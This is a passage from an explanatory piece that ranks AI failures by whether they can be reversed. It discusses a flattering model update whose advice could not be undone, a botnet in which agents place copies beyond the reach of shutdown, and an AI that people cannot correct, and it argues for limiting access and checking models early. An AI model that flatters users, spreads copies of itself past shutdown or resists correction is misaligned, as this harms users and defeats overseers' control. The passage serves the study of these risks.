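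| There is time before the next failure | Yes | Uncertain | No |

Even the flattering update could not be fully reversed for every user, because OpenAI could restore the old model but could not undo any impulsive decision a user had made on the new model's advice.

The botnet is the hardest case to classify. The world economy could survive a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars. But if the botnet also disabled power stations and hospitals, people would die, and repair crews might lack the communications they needed to restore the network. Switching off the original model would not remove copies or programs that agents had already placed elsewhere. Backup generators, offline records and spare equipment could keep this failure recoverable.

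Most of the table's answers for an AI that people cannot correct follow from the description of that AI, so the table cannot show how likely such an AI is. But it shows that better recovery plans would not help much once one existed. People would have to act earlier, by limiting what an AI can reach, checking it while they can still change it, or not building it.

They may not know at the time which column they are in. When the monitoring alarm sounded on 27 June, the on-call staff at OpenAI wrongly treated it as a fault that could wait, but they still had time to discover their mistake.
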